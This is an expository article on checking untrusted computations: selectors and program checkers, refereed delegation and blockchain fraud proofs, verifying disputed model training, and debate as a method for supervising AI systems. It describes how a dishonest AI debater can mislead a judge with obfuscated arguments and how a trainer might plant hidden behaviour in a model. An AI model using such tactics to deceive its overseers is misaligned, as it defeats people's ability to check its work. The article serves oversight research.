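A selector for two solutions can also handle a larger group with at least one honest member. The judge runs every solution on x and uses the selector to decide between two that disagree. It removes the loser and repeats this until all the remaining solutions give the same answer. With 18 solutions, this takes at most 17 comparisons. A deterministic selector never eliminates an honest solution, so one honest solution is enough even if the other 17 share a mistake.

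The way the solutions are built can guarantee that one of them is honest. Suppose a program works perfectly when a three-bit setting has the right value, but nobody knows that value. The eight possible values give eight solutions, at least one of which is honest. The judge can use a selector to get correct answers without first finding the right value. Hirahara introduced selectors to remove short hints of this kind, called advice.

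### Checking one program alone

In *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, Blum and Kannan (1995) considered the harder case of a judge with only one untrusted program. A *program checker* runs the program on the input in question and on other inputs, then accepts or rejects. It must usually accept if the program is right on every input, and usually reject if the program's answer on the input in question is wrong. If that answer is right but the program makes mistakes on other inputs, the checker may accept or reject.

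A checker can be turned directly into a selector. The judge runs the checker on A and uses A's answer if the checker accepts, or B's if it rejects. If A is honest, the checker will probably accept it. If A's answer is wrong, B must be the honest one, and the checker will probably reject A.

When Hirahara wrote, nobody knew whether the reverse is always possible. Satisfiability has a deterministic selector, but no checker was known for it or any other NP-complete problem. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, the class of problems where every "yes" has a short witness.

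Suppose a program outputs "no" for every formula that still has variables. If a formula has 100 variables and only one choice of values makes it true, the program is wrong about the formula. Yet its answers are consistent, because it also outputs "no" with the first variable set to true and with it set to false. The contradiction appears only when every variable has the right value, and a judge with no other information would have to find that choice among 2¹⁰⁰. If a second program is correct, the judge can find the choice by setting one variable at a time and keeping the value for which that program outputs "yes", as in the extraction of a witness.

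*Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) shows that NP-complete problems have checkers, under a broader definition, if a special type of proof exists. Under Blum and Kannan's definition, the hardest problems in EXP^NP have no checkers unless EXP^NP equals NEXP. Selectors therefore seem to work for strictly more problems than these checkers do.

Checkers exist for many counting problems, and they use random choices in place of the second program. Suppose the true counts for two parts of a problem are 3 and 1, but a program gives 4 and 1. A judge who examined one part at random would miss the error half the time, because the second count is correct. But the judge can also draw a line through each pair of counts, with the first count at z = 0 and the second at z = 1. The true line is 3 − 2z and the program's line is 4 − 3z. They meet only at z = 1, so their values at a random z from a large range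 will almost always differ.

The value at such a z has to be the count for a smaller problem, so that the judge can check it in the next round. For some counting problems, the count is a polynomial in the input's data, so the judge can mix the two parts in proportions that depend on z and get another problem of the same size as one part. Hirahara and Shimizu (2020), in *Nearly Optimal Average-Case Complexity of Counting Bicliques Under SETH*, build a checker this way for counting certain patterns in a network, halving the number of points each round. A false total almost always leads to another false claim about the smaller problem, and the judge can compute the count for the last problem directly.

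### When both solutions are sometimes wrong

The guarantee for selectors requires at least one solution to be right on every input. If both make mistakes, the procedure can reject the solution that was right on the disputed input. Suppose the two coin programs give the following answers.

| Count | Correct answer | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| W(6, {1, 3, 4}) | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| W(6, {1, 3}) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
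| W(2, {1, 3, 4}) | 1 | 2 | 2 |

With either program's answers, the rule gives 3 + 2 = 5. This matches B's total but not A's, so the procedure returns 5. A was right about the disputed input but loses because both programs made the same mistake on a smaller one. The procedure follows only disagreements, so it never examines that mistake.

The judge has proved only that A is wrong on at least one of the three inputs. For any two solutions, when the procedure stops, at least one of them has contradicted itself or given a wrong answer on an input small enough for the rule to settle directly. The procedure therefore reliably finds an error, but without the promise, it doesn't show that the other solution is right, and the error may not even affect the original input.

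For learned models, the promise is rarely fully realistic. Settling a single dispute requires somewhat less, because one of the models only has to be right on the original input and the inputs the procedure uses. For the 100 switches, that could still be 201 inputs. If a model is wrong on 1 percent of inputs and its errors are independent, it has a 13 percent chance of getting all 201 right. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, the chance is 82 percent. Some errors wouldn't change the verdict, but the judge couldn't tell which ones.

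Real errors are unlikely to be independent. The smaller inputs may also differ from a model's training data, for example if it was trained on complete problems and now has to count settings with 90 of the 100 switches fixed. A judge can reduce the risk by checking some of the answers on which the models agree. In the coin example, the judge can easily see that only 1s fit into an amount of 2, which exposes the shared mistake.

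For some mathematical problems, a judge can usually get the correct answer for any input from a solution that is right on most inputs. Suppose the task is to multiply a number x by a fixed secret number and give the remainder after division by a large prime p. The judge picks a random number r below p, runs the solution on r and on the remainder of x + r, and subtracts the first answer from the second. If both answers are right, the remainder of this difference is the correct answer for x. Each of the two inputs is random on its own, so if the solution errs on 1 percent of inputs, this method gives the correct answer at least 98 percent of the time, even if the solution is always wrong when run directly on x.

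The same method works for polynomials. For degree n, the judge needs n + 1 answers, so the risk of an error is at most n + 1 times the solution's error rate.

Hirahara and Shimizu combine this kind of correction with their checker to build a selector that needs only one of the two solutions to be mostly correct. The problem is to count the places in a network where each of a points links to each of b others. For any fixed a of at least 8, the count takes about nᵃ steps in a network of n points. Under a widely studied conjecture, no method can do much better when b is large enough. The selector itself takes only about n² steps, and the number of times it runs the two solutions grows no faster than a power of log n.

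One of the solutions must still be right on nearly all random networks, and the permitted error rate shrinks slowly as the networks grow. The method also depends on the count being a polynomial, which lets the judge combine answers on random networks into the answer for a particular one. Nobody knows a comparable way to work out one patient's correct diagnosis from a model's diagnoses of random patients.

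## Moving a hard dispute to one step of a computation or an argument

Many problems, such as diagnosing a patient, have no known rule that links one case to simpler ones. But a program still reaches its output in a series of steps. If two parties run the same program on the same input and report different outputs, at least one of them made an error at some step, and a judge may be able to check that step alone.

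Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013), in *Refereed delegation of computation*, developed this idea for clients who rent computing power from servers they don't trust. The client gives the same job to several servers and is sure to find the correct result if at least one is honest.

### Finding the disputed step

Suppose a program starts with 2 and repeats one step eight times: square the number, add 1 and keep the last two digits. A reports 26 as the result and B reports 1. The table shows each party's number after every step, though the judge sees only the ones it asks for.

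| After step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 26 | 77 | 30 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 26 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 26 | 77 | 30 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 1 |

1. The judge asks for the number after step 4. Both parties answer 30, so they must part later.
2. After step 6, A has 2 and B has 3, so they part at step 5 or 6.
3. After step 5, both have 1, which leaves step 6.
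4. The judge carries out step 6. Since 1² + 1 = 2, B is wrong.

Each question halves the range, so a million steps take about 20 questions and a trillion take about 40. The judge carries out only one step in either case.

The judge never checks the numbers on which the parties agree, or anything after step 6. If A had made a mistake at step 7, A would still have won despite having a wrong result. As with selectors, the winner's output is certain to be correct only if one party is honest.

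In a real program, the state between two steps includes the computer's entire memory, which may be many gigabytes. The parties therefore send a *hash* of each state, a short fingerprint that is practically impossible to reproduce with different data. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) explains how the judge can carry out the disputed step without receiving the whole memory. Each party hashes every word of memory, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. To prove that a word was in memory, a party sends the word and one neighbouring hash from each level, and the judge recomputes the final hash. For a memory of a million words, that takes 20 neighbouring hashes. A single instruction uses only a few words, so a few such proofs are enough.

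### Disputes on a blockchain

The computers that run the Ethereum blockchain all repeat the same calculations, which makes computing on it expensive. Arbitrum processes transactions elsewhere and reports the results to Ethereum. Since February 2025, Arbitrum's main network has used a procedure called BoLD, which lets anyone challenge a false report and have the dispute settled on Ethereum.

According to Arbitrum's technical guide *BoLD*, one report can cover up to 2²⁶ blocks of transactions, and a single block can involve up to 2⁴² instructions. The parties narrow their dispute to one block, then to a stretch of 2²³ instructions within it, and finally to one instruction, which Ethereum executes. Narrowing about 3 × 10²⁰ instructions to one takes at most 68 halvings.

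The procedure takes time and money. A report becomes final only after 6.4 days without a challenge, so users who withdraw funds to Ethereum have to wait. Making a report requires a deposit of 3,600 ether (Ethereum's currency), and taking a dispute to the finer levels requires further deposits of 555 and 79 ether. The losing side forfeits its deposits. Shoup's *Fraud Proof Protocols* estimated in 2025 that the network fees for a dispute with 26 halvings would be about 1.3 ether, or roughly $2,700 at the exchange rate he used. The estimate is for a simplified version in which a cryptographic proof replaces the search within a block.

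The deposits are large because an attacker can make many false claims under different names to try to exhaust the honest party's money. Nehab and Teixeira reduce this problem with a tournament that also matches false claims against each other. Against 1,000 false claims, the honest party then plays about 10 rounds instead of 1,000 matches. But an attacker could submit the correct result and lose on purpose. *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) explains that to prevent this, each claim includes a hash of the entire sequence of states, and every later answer must match it.

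The judge's code has to be right too. Cartesi's *PRT Honeypot Postmortem* describes a bug that froze a tournament of this kind during a test and permanently locked about $1,000 of the Cartesi Foundation's money, but did not cause a wrong verdict.

### Disputes about training a model

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to machine learning. A client might pay two companies to train the same model from the same data and starting values, but receive different models. One company may have cut the training short or planted a hidden behaviour.

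The training state consists of the model's weights and some data that the training procedure keeps about them. Hashing it takes about 2.5 seconds for a model with 1 billion parameters and 15 seconds for one with 8 billion. That is too slow to do after each of many thousands of steps, so the companies save the state at only a few points. In a dispute, they rerun the stretch between the last saved state on which they agree and the next one, saving more often, and repeat this until they reach a single training step. With 20 saved states per round, each company reruns less than 6 percent of the training. With 100, it reruns about 1 percent but needs several terabytes of storage for the larger model.

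One training step is still too much work for a small client. It consists of many operations, such as matrix multiplications, so the companies compare hashes of each operation's inputs and outputs to find the first operation where they differ. The client then runs that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

Honest companies can also get different results, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can change the rounded total. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum is rounded down, but adding the two 0.4s together first and then adding 100 gives 101. Different graphics processors (GPUs) add numbers in different orders. Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that fixes the order, and measured how much slower it was than the usual software.

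| Model | GPU | Extra time to run | Extra time to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

Two companies training the 1-billion-parameter model on the A100 therefore together use about 3.3 times as much computing time as one company using ordinary software. A cryptographic proof of correct training would need only one company, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing it takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the training. Their library works only on single GPUs with 32-bit numbers, while developers train large models on many GPUs, often with shorter numbers.

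The client also needs a reason to believe that one company is honest. Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019), in *Outsourcing Computation*, use payments to provide one. Both companies receive a normal fee if their reports match. If the reports differ, the judge finds the disputed step and pays the winner far more. If the companies agree to submit the same made-up result, each would then gain by secretly doing the work and reporting the true result. The scheme fails if they can make a binding deal, for example to share the winner's reward.

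### Agreeing on a method

Nehab and colleagues state that all these procedures require the parties and the judge to agree on the starting state and on the rule that leads from each state to the next. Two different solutions to a problem don't meet this requirement. The greedy coin program pays 102 with 27 coins and the other program uses 26, but both may have followed their own instructions correctly. Their steps differ from the start, so the judge has no matching steps to compare.

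The parties can get around this by agreeing on a third method and arguing about its result. Let f(a) again be the fewest coins that pay the amount a with coins worth 1, 3 and 4. Starting from f(0) = 0, anyone can fill in a table of f(1), f(2) and so on with the rule

f(a) = 1 + min(f(a − 1), f(a − 3), f(a − 4)),

leaving out negative amounts. Suppose the greedy program's advocate submits a table with that program's numbers, ending in f(102) = 27, while the other party's table ends in 26. The judge needs at most seven questions to find that the tables agree up to 5 and part at 6, where the advocate has 3 and the other party has 2. The correct entry is 1 + min(f(5), f(3), f(2)) = 1 + min(2, 1, 2) = 2, so the advocate's table is wrong.

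Reducing the input until a slow reference program could handle it also led to the amount 6, but left the dispute about 102 open. Here the verdict on 6 also settles the dispute about 102, provided that one party filled in the table honestly.

This approach needs a method that both parties accept as correct and have the resources to run. For many tasks, nobody can write such a method as a program. For example, whether a contract protects the buyer depends on how people would read each clause.

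### Debate

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work is too complicated to check directly. Two systems defend opposing answers, and a person judges which one wins. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a more practical version, in which the honest side needs little more computation than solving the problem takes, and the judge needs far less.

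If people always give the same answer to the same question, the procedure is short. A writes out the whole argument, B points to a step that it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. A might adapt its account to B's objections, so the judge and B can also question a copy of A that has not seen the exchange.

But people often disagree. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn plans to collect studies, leave out those with clearly flawed methods, and analyse the rest. Raters may disagree about whether a particular study is clearly flawed, so each such step has a probability of "yes" instead of a fixed answer.

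1. A states the probability that a person would answer "yes", say 75 percent.
2. A and B each pick a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
3. If the result is at most 0.75, the answer for this step is "yes". Here it is, so A leaves the study out.
4. B either lets the step pass or stops the debate. If B stops it, the judge puts the question to human raters. A wins if the share who say "yes" is close enough to 75 percent, and B wins if it is not.

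If B never stops the debate, the answer at the last step is the verdict. The shared random number prevents A from settling every doubtful question in its own favour. If either side picks its number fairly, the shared number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

The debaters don't have to agree on the plan beforehand. A can propose a plan and justify each part, and checking those justifications becomes part of the argument that B can attack. Each solution can therefore have its own argument, even if the two work in entirely different ways, as long as both sides accept the same instructions for checking arguments.

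### How many judgements the judge needs

The number of human answers needed depends on how sensitive the verdict is to small changes in people's judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a constant K. If the probability that a person answers "yes" changes by at most δ for every question, the probability that the whole procedure ends in "yes" must change by less than K·δ.

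Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and succeeds only if people accept all of them. If acceptance falls from 100 to 99.9 percent at every step, the chance of success falls from 100 to about 37 percent, so K is in the hundreds. A majority vote over 1,000 judgements is much less sensitive. If people say "yes" to each question 90 percent of the time, that share must fall by about 40 points to change the majority, so K is below 2.5.

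A can misstate every probability slightly without B being able to prove it, and together they can shift the verdict by up to K times the largest misstatement. The judge therefore has to detect misstatements of about 1/K. Measuring a proportion that precisely takes on the order of K² answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove this bound. The bound doesn't depend on the length of the argument, because the judge examines at most one step. The honest side wins at least 60 percent of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes an error less likely.

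The number of answers can still be very large. The published procedure has the judge collect 192·d²·ln 100 answers, where d is 150K rounded up. Even for K = 1, this is about 20 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose these constants to make the proof work, and a practical version would have to use far fewer answers. Estimating a proportion to within 10 percentage points, for example, takes fewer than 200 answers, but such a loose check would let A make much larger misstatements without being caught.

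The proof also assumes that the debaters can predict people's answers very accurately and that people could check the entire argument themselves given enough time. If most people would overlook a flaw in a step, A can correctly predict that they will accept the step, and B cannot win by stopping there. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to handle questions that people systematically get wrong, and the NYU pilots were too small to show how often real judges fail.

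### Flaws that nobody can locate

B can go through A's argument only if each step is quick to check. In more ambitious forms of debate, a step can itself be a claim that needs a long argument. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater can exploit this, and called it the *obfuscated argument problem*. The debater quickly produces a flawed argument, and the honest opponent may need exponentially long to find the flaw.

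Suppose B knows that the conclusion of a 1,000-step argument is false, but every step looks plausible and B can't tell which one is wrong. A may not know either. If B has to pick a step at random, it has one chance in a thousand of finding the flaw, so A will usually win. The judge can't side with B whenever B says there must be a flaw somewhere, because B could say the same about a correct argument.

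In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed *prover–estimator debate* as a remedy. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover must then pick a probability it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. The estimator can give each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9 percent chance of being right without finding the flaw. If the errors are independent, the chance that all the steps are right is then only about 37 percent. A prover that also doesn't know where the flaw is will find these probabilities hard to improve on.

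The guarantee requires arguments whose conclusions don't depend on very small changes in these probabilities. A long chain of reasoning in which every step must hold does depend on them. An honest prover with only such an argument may fail to convince the judge of a true claim, so the protocol rejects some true arguments in order to guard against some false ones.

### Proofs from a single party

Debate also needs a capable opponent. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that the two systems may differ in ability, have no real incentive to oppose each other, or both be dishonest. They instead look for procedures in which a single untrusted system, the prover, convinces the judge.

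No such procedure can work for every computation that relies on outside answers, such as human judgements or entries in a database. Chen and colleagues cite a proof of this by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. For example, a computation might collect 1,000 unpredictable yes-or-no answers and output whether the number of "yes" answers is even or odd. Changing any one answer reverses the output. If the prover misreports one answer and the judge checks 100 at random, the judge has a 10 percent chance of noticing. The judge would have to check all 1,000 to be sure, which amounts to doing the work alone. In a debate, an honest opponent can name the false answer, at least if the answers don't vary from one person to the next.

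Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility by limiting the kind of computation or the kind of outside source. They call a computation *robust* if changing a small fraction ε of the answers never changes the output. Suppose the output is the majority of 1,000 answers and 700 of them are "yes". The prover has to misreport more than 200 answers to reverse the result, and a judge who checks 20 at random will find at least one false answer about 99 percent of the time. If the prover can't break the cryptography involved, the judge needs on the order of 1/ε checks, however many answers the computation uses.

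The judge doesn't have the resources to repeat the rest of the computation, so the prover first has to convince it that the reported answers lead to the claimed output. They use a type of interactive proof in which the judge reads only a few of the answers. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover could also change the earlier answers after learning which ones the judge will check. To prevent this, the prover in one of the protocols starts by sending checksums, which are short values computed from all the answers, and later proves that its answers match them.

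Chen and colleagues argue that computations based on human judgement ought to be robust anyway, since people make mistakes and a result that depends on every single answer means little. Asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer can often make a task more robust, but it multiplies the number of answers the prover has to supply and doesn't help if most people make the same mistake.

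The other case covers any computation, but the outside source must be a polynomial of low degree. As in the selector for outputs too long to read, checking a random point usually exposes a false account, so the judge needs only one query. Any database can be rewritten as such a polynomial, but someone then has to compute its value at points that don't correspond to any entry. No one knows how to do this when the source is human judgement.

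### Disputes that no reduction reaches

Suppose two models put the chance of rain tomorrow at 70 and 40 percent. Refereed delegation can show that each model's calculation ran correctly, and a debate might reveal that one of them left out a pressure reading. Neither method can show whether it will rain. In the protein example from Canetti and colleagues, the judge could fall back on an expensive experiment, but no experiment done today can settle tomorrow's weather. Matters of taste have a different difficulty. If two programs each compose a tune for an advertisement, there may be facts about who prefers which tune but none about which is better.

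The judge can look for another input on which the two solutions disagree. For weather models, this could be a past date for which the outcome is on record. Running both models again usually takes little compute, but if the outcome was in a model's training data, a correct forecast is weak evidence that the model is accurate. The original dispute also remains unresolved, and a judge who always replaces hard cases with easy ones may rank the two solutions wrongly.

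Waiting for the outcome avoids these problems, but the answer may come after people have to act on one of the forecasts. One outcome is also weak evidence about a probability. Rain shifts the odds towards the 70 percent forecast and away from the 40 percent one by a factor of only 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. If the chance of rain really is 70 percent and the models repeat these forecasts every day, it takes about 16 days on average to move from even odds to 20 to 1, assuming that one day's weather doesn't affect the next. For a forecast about the next 30 years, nobody can collect that many cases in time.

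The judge can also abstain, but this leaves the comparison less certain, and someone may still have to choose between the two solutions without a verdict. Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a wrong verdict leads to ten hours of repairs and an abstention to two hours of delay, the judge should abstain whenever the chance of being wrong is above 20 percent. With the two tunes, abstaining may do almost no harm, because the client can listen to both and pick one.
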